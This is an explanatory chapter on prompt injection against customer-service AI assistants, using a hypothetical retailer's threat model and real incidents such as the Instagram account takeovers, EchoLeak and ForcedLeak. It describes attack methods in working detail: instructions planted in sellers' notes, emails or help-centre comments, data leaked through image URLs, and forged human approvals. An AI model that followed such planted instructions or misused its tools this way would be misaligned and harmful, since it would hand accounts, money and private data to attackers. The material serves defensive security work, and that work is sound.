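# Prompt injection and security toolkits for task-oriented AI assistants

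## Task-oriented assistants and how prompt injection reaches them

A task-oriented assistant is a conversational system that completes defined jobs for a user, such as cancelling an order, booking a flight or changing the email address on an account. Many companies now let a large language model run the whole conversation and operate the company's software. A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Unlike older assistants, those built on these models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes the model act against the intentions of its developer or user. The text can come from the customer in the chat, or from an email, a web page or a database field that the model reads during a task.

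The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the assistant can do. An attacker who tricks a shop's assistant into paying out refunds steals money, while one who tricks a translation program into printing nonsense does little damage.

### The classical system and what the model replaces

Before language models, engineers usually built task-oriented assistants from four parts. Suppose a customer asks to cancel the boots she bought on Monday. The understanding component assigns the message to one of a fixed set of intents, here "cancel an order", and picks out the details "boots" and "Monday". The state tracker writes these into the dialogue state, the system's record of which business process is active, which facts it has and what it has verified. The process is a flow, a series of steps that developers wrote in advance and that ordinary code executes. Each fact the flow needs, such as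 an order number, is a slot. The policy compares the state with the flow and picks the next step, which here is to ask for the missing order number. The response component turns that decision into a sentence, often by filling in a template.

Such systems were rigid, and a customer who phrased things in an unexpected way could get stuck. This rigidity also protected the systems. Whatever a customer typed, the understanding component could return only an intent from the list and strings for the slots. A cleverly worded message might start the wrong flow, but it could not create an action that nobody had programmed, and it could not set the "identity verified" field to true, because only the login code wrote to that field. Text from the company's own records never passed through the understanding component. If an order had a note attached, the software only displayed it as a string of characters.

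A language model can take over all four parts. It can identify what the customer wants without a list of intents, and the text of the conversation serves as its memory. The policy becomes a few paragraphs of English in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. The system prompt comes before the conversation, and the customer usually cannot see it. The model also writes the replies. To take actions such as issuing a refund or looking something up in a database, it makes tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out.

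Customers can then speak as they like, and developers can add a job by describing it. But the system loses the narrow interfaces between its parts. One piece of code used to decide whether the customer counted as verified. The model now infers this from the text in its input, so anybody who can add to that text can influence the inference. There are also intermediate designs, such as Rasa's CALM, in which a model picks the flow and code executes it.

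### One turn in a retailer's assistant

A hypothetical retailer's support assistant has five tools: `find_order` looks up an order, `cancel_order` cancels one, `issue_refund` issues a refund, `change_email` replaces the email address on a customer's account, and `send_transcript` emails a copy of the conversation. A customer asks when order 48213 will arrive. By the time the assistant answers, the model has received the illustrative text below.

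| Part of the text | Content in this turn | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's role, the returns policy, descriptions of the five tools, a rule to verify customers before changing anything | The retailer's developers |
| History | The customer's greeting and the assistant's first reply | The customer and the model |
| New message | The question about order 48213 | The customer |
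| Retrieved document | A help-centre article on delivery times, with readers' comments underneath | The retailer's staff, and anyone who leaves a comment |
| Tool result | The order record: status, address, and a free-text note from the seller | The retailer's systems and an outside seller |

The software joins the first four parts into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, `find_order` with the number 48213. Ordinary code parses the call, fetches the record, adds it to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. On this second pass, the model writes its answer to the customer. Its input now includes text written by a seller whom neither the customer nor the retailer's developers have met.

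Suppose the seller's note has a line about packaging, followed by an instruction to the assistant to replace the account's email address with one that the seller controls. On the second pass, the model may produce a `change_email` call instead of a delivery date. Whether it does depends on the model, the wording and chance. If it does, the call will be well-formed, so software that checks only the form will run it. The seller can then ask the shop for a password reset and take over the account without ever chatting with the assistant. Security engineers call an assistant in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone without them has induced to use them on his behalf.

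### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The seller's note is an indirect prompt injection because it arrives in content that the model reads. A direct injection is one that the user types, such as a message to the same assistant in which a customer poses as the retailer's head office and announces that refunds no longer need an order number.

Direct prompt injection was discovered first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were vulnerable to something like a "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025), the software developer whose blog spread the term, credits that user with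 coining it four months before he did. Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the day after Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence into French, would print something else if the sentence itself asked for that. He traced the fault to developers' ordinary practice of joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. Within days people used the technique to make a recruitment startup's Twitter bot print its instructions.

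In all of these cases the attacker typed directly into the target program. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) was the first paper to describe attacks that don't require this. The researchers placed instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and tested the method on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Edge, and they found that text on the page could steer the model even if it was invisible to the user. An attacker could also email the text to an assistant that reads mail, or persuade a user to paste it in. Because the retrieved text could determine which tools the model called and how, the paper compared processing it to running untrusted code. The demonstrations were qualitative and used models from early 2023, so they showed that the attack was possible but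 not how often it would work.

Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking. Willison (2025) distinguished the two in March 2024, in *Prompt injection*, a running series of his posts. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the model's own safety training, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works only if the application combines trusted and untrusted text. The difference matters when buying a detector (a classifier that labels text as a likely attack or as harmless), because one trained on jailbreaks will flag text based on forbidden subjects. A request to send a transcript to a particular email address contains no forbidden subject, and for the retailer it may be an attack or a routine task, depending on who wrote it.

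Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Developers often put safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and a jailbreaking technique can defeat a model that is supposed to detect injections. Usage of the terms also varies. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE's ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection.

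Definitions also differ on whether the user can be the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits prompt injection to cases where a third party, someone other than the user, misleads the model. That suits a personal assistant, where the user is the person to protect. The retailer's assistant also has to protect the retailer and its other customers, and the user may well be the attacker. The wider definition, which covers both direct and indirect injection, fits this case better.

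### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a careless program builds a query by pasting a customer's input, such as an order number, directly into a line of SQL. If the input contains the right punctuation, the database treats the rest of it as commands. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the order number, which fixes what the database will search and return. It sends the order number separately, and the database treats whatever the customer typed purely as a value to compare with stored order numbers.

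In his first post, Willison hoped that language models could also take instructions and data as separate inputs. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that such parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

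In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the fullest case that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. He argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, and that parameterised queries work by enforcing the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from all the text so far. The system prompt, the customer's question and the seller's note all enter that prediction together, so no step can enforce a rule that one stretch is "only data". Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the data for it, or scan for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that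 does not make it.

David C therefore proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm it causes. When a model calls tools, the designer should assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to those tools. The retailer should plan as though anyone who can write a seller's note could call all five tools. If the business cannot accept the risk that remains after every precaution, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

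A model that only predicts the next token can still learn to distinguish instructions from data. The software around it marks where each part of the text begins, and can reserve those markers so that no customer can type them. The model can learn that instructions inside a tool result usually go unanswered. But this is only a learned tendency, and the model could still follow the seller's note at any time, whereas the database has no way to execute a bound value. An early example is a GPT-3 model that accepted instruction and input as separate parameters. Text in the input could still take control, as Willison noted in an update to his 2022 post. More recently, Willison reported an experiment in which rewording injected text to look less like the format the model expected in a given role cut average attack success from 61% to 10%, which suggests that models distinguish between roles partly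 by the style of the text.

The NCSC argument is a strong reason to distrust anyone who sells a complete cure. It doesn't include an estimate of how often a well-trained model will go wrong, and David C presents it only as likely to be true of current models. A future architecture might keep instructions and data apart in a way that today's do not. The argument is also only about the model, so developers can still enforce rules in the surrounding software. If the retailer's code refuses every `change_email` call until the customer has entered a code from her old address, the seller's note can confuse the model completely without changing the email address. David C therefore prioritizes such deterministic safeguards over attempts to keep malicious text from reaching the model.

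### What three fields contribute

Dialogue engineering provided much of this control before anyone needed it for security. A cancellation flow can ask for an order number, check that the order belongs to the customer and confirm that it has not shipped, always in that order, however the model interprets the conversation. An explicit dialogue state stores facts such as "verified" where a persuasive message cannot change them. A narrow scope also helps, since an assistant with no tool for changing a delivery address cannot redirect a parcel. Flows give less control over the wording of replies, so a model may still repeat a false claim or reveal something private.

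AI safety researchers train the model itself to rank the developer's instructions above text from elsewhere, and they test it by attacking it. OpenAI lists both among its defences, along with automated monitoring and confirmation prompts. Better training makes the seller's note less likely to succeed, as well as attacks that no one has written a rule against. But training cannot guarantee that an attack will fail, and the retailer cannot inspect what the model has learned.

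The habit of assuming that some attack will succeed comes from cybersecurity. Threat modelling means listing who might attack, how they might get in, and what they might want, before choosing a defence. Least privilege means giving each component only the rights it needs for its job. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. For example, a seller isn't allowed to change a customer's email address, so the model shouldn't be allowed to either while it is processing the seller's note. Monitoring catches some of the remaining attacks. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and David C recommends logging tool calls because a run of failed calls may be the first visible sign.

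People trained in one of these fields have often known little of the other two, but this has begun to change. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna, covered much of the material in one afternoon. The schedule on the tutorial's website (ACL, *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, 2025) lists half an hour on content safety, half an hour on attacks and assessment tools, and a session on attacks against a model's training that also covers the ranking of instructions. Another half hour is for dialogue rails, which are programmable rules that check or steer a conversation at fixed points, such as those in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. The final sessions are on multilingual systems and steering a model while it generates text. No session is listed on tool permissions,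 so the tutorial's cybersecurity content is mostly about attacks. ACL's special interest group on security held its first workshop, *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (ACL, 2025), on 1 August of that year.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Attacks on language models are less repeatable than ordinary software exploits, which tend to work every time once they work at all. *LLM Security* (2025), the security slides from the ACL tutorial, notes that the same attack gives different results when repeated, and that its success also depends on the action it asks for. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal.

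The attack success rate can differ a good deal depending on whether it is counted by attempt or by task. Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer tests 40 legitimate tasks and plants an injection in each, in five different wordings, for a total of 200 runs. If six of the injections succeed, spread over five tasks, the attack success rate is 3% by attempt (6 of 200) and 12.5% by task (5 of 40). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With illustrative values of p = 1% and k = 100, that probability is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should succeed more often than this formula predicts.

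An adaptive attack, which is revised in response to the defence it faces, can succeed far more often than a fixed one. Willison summarises an October 2025 paper in which fourteen researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Against Spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text for the model, fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time and automated adaptive attacks 99%. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

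An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless to the shop, so testers also need to measure utility under attack, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes while someone is attacking it. If the retailer's assistant finishes the customer's task in 170 of the 200 runs with an injection present, its utility under attack is 85%. If it finishes 38 of the 40 tasks when nobody interferes, its ordinary utility is 95%. The attacks have then lowered task completion by ten percentage points, which can happen even if they never change an email address. Testers have to state how they count a run in which the customer gets her delivery date but the seller takes over her account, because a tester who checks only whether the customer got an answer will record that run as a success.

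## Listing what an attacker can reach and what can be lost

The seller's note is dangerous only because the model that reads it can also call `change_email`. Security engineers look for such combinations with source–sink analysis. A source is a place where an attacker can put text, and a sink is an action or output that can do harm. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu describe how the company applies this method to ChatGPT, where most attacks are attempts to make the assistant send private information to a third party. A team can list its own assistant's sources and sinks before anyone attacks it, because neither list depends on how an attacker words the text.

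### From parties to ranked pairs

The team first lists the people involved. For the retailer, these are logged-in customers, impostors who claim to be customers, outside sellers, readers who comment on help-centre articles, and staff. Customers need protection, but they might also steal. The team then notes what each party is allowed to do. For example, a customer may change her own email address, and a seller may describe the goods he ships.

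The team then goes through the model's input piece by piece and notes who can write each one. In the turn about order 48213, outsiders write three pieces: the chat message, the seller's note and the readers' comments. Teams easily overlook text that a customer typed somewhere else weeks earlier, such as a delivery instruction or the reason for a return. They should also keep a source on the list even if they expect its text to look innocent. Shadwell and Spânu reproduce a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that looks like a colleague's email about a restructuring. Its action items include a remark that the assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to an online "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

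All five of the retailer's tools are sinks, including `find_order`, which changes nothing but can put a stranger's name and address into the text from which the model writes its reply. The reply is a sixth sink, and some attackers need no other. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the security firm Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey runs on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and connected it to a test copy of a Salesforce customer database. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that the researchers got the agent to hand over the entire database, and that Microsoft has since blocked the injection they used. A reply can also help an attacker plan. In *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag describes extracting the system prompt and tool definitions from a live support chatbot using only a browser.

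A reply can also bind the company. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's written policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

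The Air Canada ruling matters to the retailer because Moffatt's claim rested on his reasonable reliance on what he had read, although the case involved no attack and a small-claims ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Someone who spends an hour coaxing an absurd promise out of the assistant can hardly show reasonable reliance. But if a stranger plants a false discount in a help-centre comment and the assistant repeats it, customers who see the offer can rely on it as innocently as Moffatt did.

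Three outside sources and six sinks make 18 pairs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides notation that helps find the dangerous ones. It represents permissions as a graph G = (S, R), where S contains the assistant and every person, tool, file and account, and R contains the pair (a, b) whenever a may access or influence b. The retailer's R contains (assistant, customer's email address) but not (seller, customer's email address). Wherever the assistant has access that an outside source lacks, a confused deputy attack is possible. The graph is less useful for refunds, because a customer's right to one depends on facts such as whether she has sent the boots back.

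Ranking comes last. The table below gives the worst pairs for the retailer's assistant, in an illustrative order.

| Rank | Attacker | Source | Sink | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impostor | Chat message | `change_email` | Takes over any customer's account, and then the next one |
| 2 | Outside seller | Note on an order | `change_email` | Takes over the account of any customer who asks about that seller's goods |
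| 3 | Reader | Comment under a help article | `send_transcript` | Receives the conversations of every customer whose question brings up the article |
| 4 | Impostor | Chat message | `find_order` | Learns where a particular person lives and what she buys |
| 5 | Dishonest customer | Chat message | `issue_refund` | Keeps the goods and gets the money back, repeatedly |
| 6 | Reader | Comment under a help article | Reply | Many customers get a false offer or a fraudulent link from the shop itself |
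| 7 | Anyone | Chat message | `send_transcript` | Strangers receive fraudulent mail from the shop's address |
| 8 | Outside seller | Note on an order | `cancel_order` | Cancels the customer's orders from rival sellers |

The list ranks attackers by the worst outcome each could cause, because nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of an attack in advance. That likelihood changes with every new model and with how hard the attacker tries. But the retailer knows who its sellers are and can sue them, so a seller is probably less dangerous than second place suggests, and the team may reasonably move sellers down the list.

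The first two rows share a sink, but the same defence may not cover both. A login check stops the impostor but not the seller's note, which takes effect in a real customer's logged-in session.

### The takeovers through Meta's support assistant

The case in the top row of the table happened at Instagram in 2026. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it was rolling out its AI support assistant to Facebook and Instagram users wherever its AI was available. The assistant could already act for users on Facebook, such as by resetting passwords and changing profile settings, and Meta planned to add this on Instagram. Starting with select cases in the United States and Canada, Meta was also extending the assistant to people who could not log in, who need help most and are the hardest to identify.

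Attackers published the method on Telegram, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes it from their video. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the target's home town. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address he controlled. The system sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him set a new password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the message to the assistant from one such video, a short, polite request that included the target's username and promised to send the code. TechCrunch confirmed that a mailbox an attacker controlled received the code, according to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026).

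The code showed only that the attacker could read his own email. Meta explained the fault to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June in its *Incident Notification* (2026). The company wrote that the support tool had "functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the address the person gave in the chat matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unknown address, but it sent the reset link there instead.

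The victims included the dormant Obama White House account, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. Meta reported 20,225 affected people in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It dated the breach to 17 April and the discovery to 31 May, so attackers had 44 days before the breach was discovered. The true number of takeovers may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 local users an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the accounts' owners.

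Meta wrote that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path from live use and cancelled all reset links sent through it. It then required a security check before anyone could log in to the affected accounts again. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

Reports conflict most on whether the attack worked against accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone, as well as the password. Meta wrote that attackers could log in only to accounts without it. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers behind the video also admitted that their method failed on protected accounts, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carries a correction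 to the same effect. But The Decoder reported in *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* that two-factor authentication was "bypassed entirely", and Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the new email address let hackers complete it. Some of this conflict may come from confusion over the emailed code, which looks like a second factor but was part of the password reset. The case of Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, is harder to explain this way. According to Android Authority, she said that she lost a second account with two-factor authentication switched on, after Meta had declared the problem fixed. Meta's version is still more likely for most accounts, because the attackers supported it and had no reason to play down their own method.

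The date of the fix is also disputed. The Decoder reports an emergency patch on the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the attacks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of further takeovers after Meta announced on 1 June that it had resolved the issue.

### Prompt injection or a missing check

Experts who spoke to Reuters attributed the Meta attack to prompt injection, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). The Decoder agreed and repeated a security blog's description of the assistant as a confused deputy. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without privileged access controls, which is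 an authorization failure.

One way to decide is to imagine replacing the chat with an ordinary web form that has boxes for the username and email address. If the code behind the form contains the bug that Meta described, the form will send the reset link to a stranger just as the assistant did, so the attack does not need a language model. The attack through the seller's note would fail, because a form for changing an email address never reads notes on orders.

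Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection as one where an agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They define a direct injection as a prompt from an authorized user that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the system prompt. The Instagram attackers' request fits neither definition well, because they were not authorized users and they asked for exactly the service that the tool existed to provide. The request does break a rule that Siu and colleagues call data isolation, which requires information to flow only where permissions allow, because a reset link for one person's account went to somebody else.

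Persuading the model may still have been part of the attack. It would have been if Meta relied on the model to judge whether the person in the chat owned the account, but Meta has not published how much the model decided. The videos of the assistant linking a new address on request are compatible with this view. Meta also has an interest in separating its AI product from the bug, although its legal notice admits to a missing check, which also reflects badly on the company.

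The two explanations lead companies to different defenses. A team that blames prompt injection will look for a detector or a model that better resists manipulation. Neither would have helped Instagram much, because a user who has lost access to her old mailbox might send the same polite request as the attacker, and no classifier can tell from the text which of them owns the account. Comparing the supplied address with the stored one takes a line or two of code and works even if the model is easily manipulated.

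A retailer could also make the opposite mistake and conclude from the Meta case that it only has to verify its customers. It would still be vulnerable to the seller's note. To address that, it has to establish whether the request is the customer's own, either by preventing the note from influencing the decision or by asking her.

### Transcripts, inboxes and forged approvals

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, tested how AI customer-service agents identify the people they talk to. He presented the results at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in 2026 and said the work had earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) is the written version.

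Many support chatbots will email a copy of the conversation on request. If the user can choose the recipient, he can type a fraudulent message into the chat and have the company send it to a victim from its own support address. This attack is row 7 of the retailer's table. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire concede that most security teams would treat it as a curiosity. The attack becomes more serious if the chatbot also accepts replies by email, because it then identifies users by the sender's address. In one case the chatbot accepted a forged sender address as the victim's own. If the chatbot can also read billing statements or move money, the attacker can give it instructions in the victim's name, and in some systems he could receive the answer by copying himself on the email.

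Checking that an email comes from the domain it claims does not always help. An email can contain more than one sender address, and the researchers found that the component that authenticates the message may read a different address from the one used to look up the account. They also describe a way to make the victim's own mailbox send the malicious email. The attacker poses as the support address and emails a victim who is on holiday, with an instruction in the subject line. The victim's automatic reply then delivers the instruction to the agent from the victim's real address.

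In another of their attacks, an agent that reads a company's support inbox leaks a password reset code. The attacker tells the agent what to do with the next message from a certain online service, then asks that service to reset the company's password. The service sends a real code to the inbox, and the agent passes it to the attacker by requesting a web address that contains it.

Human approval did not reliably stop attacks either. An email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version with different contents, so an employee may approve a harmless request while the agent reads another one. In another example, the attacker's email quoted a made-up earlier approval from the support team. The operator's console displayed the quotation as a real message from a colleague, and the agent granted a refund of $4,200. The researchers also posted a comment in a company's forum about a promotional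 code that did not exist. The program that collected articles for the agent did not distinguish comments from official pages, and the agent later cited the comment to customers as a source.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or state how many systems they tried, so their account does not show how common these weaknesses are. Many of the weaknesses have little to do with misleading a model. The forged sender and the mismatched addresses would also work against an older automated system. If the retailer's customers can answer a transcript by email, the team has to add the body of the reply, any quoted text in it and the sender's address to its list of sources, because an attacker can write all three.

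### Attacks that wait in stored records

De Ceukelaire mostly attacked agents that take messages from the public. Outsiders can also reach assistants that only employees use, as two cases from 2025 show.

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. Aim Security found the weakness and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack arrived in an email, which anybody could send to an employee. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer a question, the text directed the model to other material it could access. Aim calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which a model leaks information beyond its intended context, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting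 Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

The sink was a web address in Copilot's answer. Willison explains that attacks of this kind make the model write private data into a link's address, and the attacker's server records the data when someone requests that address. The victim has to click an ordinary link, but Aim used an image, which the browser fetches as soon as it displays the answer, so the company called the attack zero-click.

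ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, worked in much the same way against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The source was the description field of a contact form that companies put on their websites to collect sales leads. An attacker filled in the form with instructions for the model. When an employee later asked the agent about the new lead, the model read the description, gathered other customer records and put them into the address of an image, which was again the sink. Salesforce restricted the domains from which its pages could load images, but the list of permitted domains included one whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce took back the domain and made Agentforce enforce a list of trusted addresses.

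In both cases the user was an employee authorized to see the data and would have passed an identity check. Neither attack needed a tool for sending mail. If the retailer's chat window displays images from any website, a reply can send customers' addresses outside the company even after the developers have removed `send_transcript`. The list of sinks therefore has to include what the surrounding software does with a reply, as well as what the customer reads.

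Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta has turned it into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three in any session without human approval. Both are quick to apply, and the retailer's assistant fails both because it reads order records and sellers' notes and can send email. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security considers the two rules helpful but incomplete, because researchers have demonstrated attacks with only two of the properties. The trifecta also describes data theft specifically. A customer who talks the assistant into an undeserved refund needs no private data or outside channel, so a team that checks only for the trifecta will miss this attack,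 which is row 5 of the table.

### What the OWASP lists add

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, maintains two lists that teams can use to check their work. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* begins with prompt injection. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, covers systems that plan and act, and begins with attacks that redirect an agent's goal.

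The lists are most useful for problems that source–sink analysis is bad at finding, such as "Unbounded Consumption". An attacker who sends the assistant thousands of long messages steals nothing, but the retailer has to pay for the computing. The entry on "System Prompt Leakage" warns developers not to keep passwords in the system prompt or rely on it to enforce permissions, and Akdag's extraction shows why. Under "Excessive Agency", the team has to justify each tool and each of its permissions. The agentic list adds "Memory and Context Poisoning", which covers instructions that stay with an agent from one conversation to the next, and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which resembles De Ceukelaire's manipulation of approvals. Both lists also have an entry on supply chains, which covers poisoned third-party tools.

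Some entries hardly apply to this assistant, which has five tools, does not execute code that the model writes, and does not communicate with other agents. A more serious limitation is that the lists cover types of weakness but not business processes. For example, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", on the agentic list, describes in general terms what happened at Instagram, but a team could discuss that entry at length without asking what happens when a customer says she has lost access to her old mailbox. OWASP also has to rank the entries for everyone, so their order does not reflect what a particular shop could lose. For this retailer, an account takeover through `change_email` matters far more than a leaked system prompt.

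The lists also barely cover customers who lie. A man who falsely claims that his parcel never arrived has not injected anything, and a perfectly secure model might still believe him. Shadwell and Spânu treat this as an old problem. A company that lets human support staff issue refunds and gift cards expects customers to mislead some of them, and it uses ordinary software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. They recommend building the controls that a human agent would have in the same situation. The retailer probably has such rules for its call centre already, and they are likely to cover false refund claims in more detail than either OWASP list.

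## Deciding how much the language model controls the conversation

The retailer's call centre already has rules about who gets a refund and who may change an email address. Developers can put those rules into code, which runs the same way whatever the model outputs, or into the system prompt, where they work only if the model follows them. The three common designs for an assistant differ in how many of these decisions they leave to the model.

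| Design | What an injected instruction can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted flows with an intent classifier | Which flow starts, and the text in its slots | The steps of the flow, and any value that only code writes |
| A model that issues commands to flows | Which flows start or stop, the values of slots, and any reply that a model words | The order of the steps, the conditions between them, and the tool each step calls |
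| A model that freely chooses tools under a written policy | Every tool call and its arguments, the reply, and whether the model makes the checks in the policy | Whatever the tools' own code refuses to do |

The first design is the safest of the three, but companies are abandoning it because it interprets customers' messages poorly. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Developers lose track of the list of intents once it reaches several hundred, and each new intent can disturb the recognition of old ones. Customers also describe their situation instead of naming a task. For example, "I lost my wallet" could mean they need to block a card or replace it. The classifier usually sees one message at a time, so it struggles when a customer answers "sadly" after the assistant asks if she is flying economy.

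### How CALM turns a message into commands

Bocklisch and his co-authors work at Rasa, which sells software for building assistants. Their paper describes the system Rasa markets as CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), which follows the second design. A flow for money transfers has a short description and steps that collect the recipient and the amount, then run the transfer. It contains nothing about how customers might phrase their answers.

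When a message arrives, the software builds a prompt from the transcript, the flow definitions and the current state, including which slots the active flow still needs and what values they allow. An assistant with too many flows for one prompt can first select those whose descriptions most resemble the message. The model responds with a sequence of commands, usually one to three. The seven available commands are: start a flow, cancel a flow, set a slot, make small talk, answer from a knowledge base, hand over to a human, and ask the customer which of several flows she means.

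The dialogue manager, which is ordinary code, validates the commands before it acts on them. The paper does not list the checks, but they presumably reject commands that refer to a flow or slot that does not exist. The manager keeps the active flows on a stack and always executes the top one. If a customer asks for her balance halfway through a transfer, the balance flow goes on top, and the transfer resumes when the balance flow finishes.

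Ready-made flows called patterns handle cancellations, corrections, interruptions and unclear requests, so developers need to write only the flow for a conversation that goes smoothly. The authors call this conversation repair. In one example, a customer who is about to confirm a transfer of $100 changes it to $110, and the assistant asks her to confirm again. The example does not show whether the software also rechecks her balance. This matters to the retailer because if a customer can correct the order number after the flow has checked that she is owed a refund, the flow may refund an order it never checked.

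The model's commands can set slots and put new flows on the stack, but they cannot directly remove or edit a flow that is already there. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user therefore cannot override the business logic through prompt injection. That is true if "business logic" means the steps the developers wrote. However, an attacker may not need to override those steps if a flow accepts false values without checking them.

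### A cancellation and a false refund claim

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant to cancel order 48213. In the same message she demands a refund for a lamp from order 47102, which she says never arrived, and adds that a supervisor has already approved it. The retailer's records show that the courier delivered the lamp in June. A model in a system like CALM might produce these illustrative commands:

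| Command | What the code does next |
|---|---|
| `StartFlow(cancel_order)` | Puts the cancellation flow on the stack |
| `SetSlot(cancel_number, 48213)` | Checks that the order is hers and has not shipped, then asks her to confirm |
| `StartFlow(refund)` | Puts the refund flow on the stack |
| `SetSlot(refund_number, 47102)` | Looks up the order and its delivery record |
| `SetSlot(refund_reason, never_arrived)` | Compares the claim with the courier's record and refuses, or passes the case to an employee |

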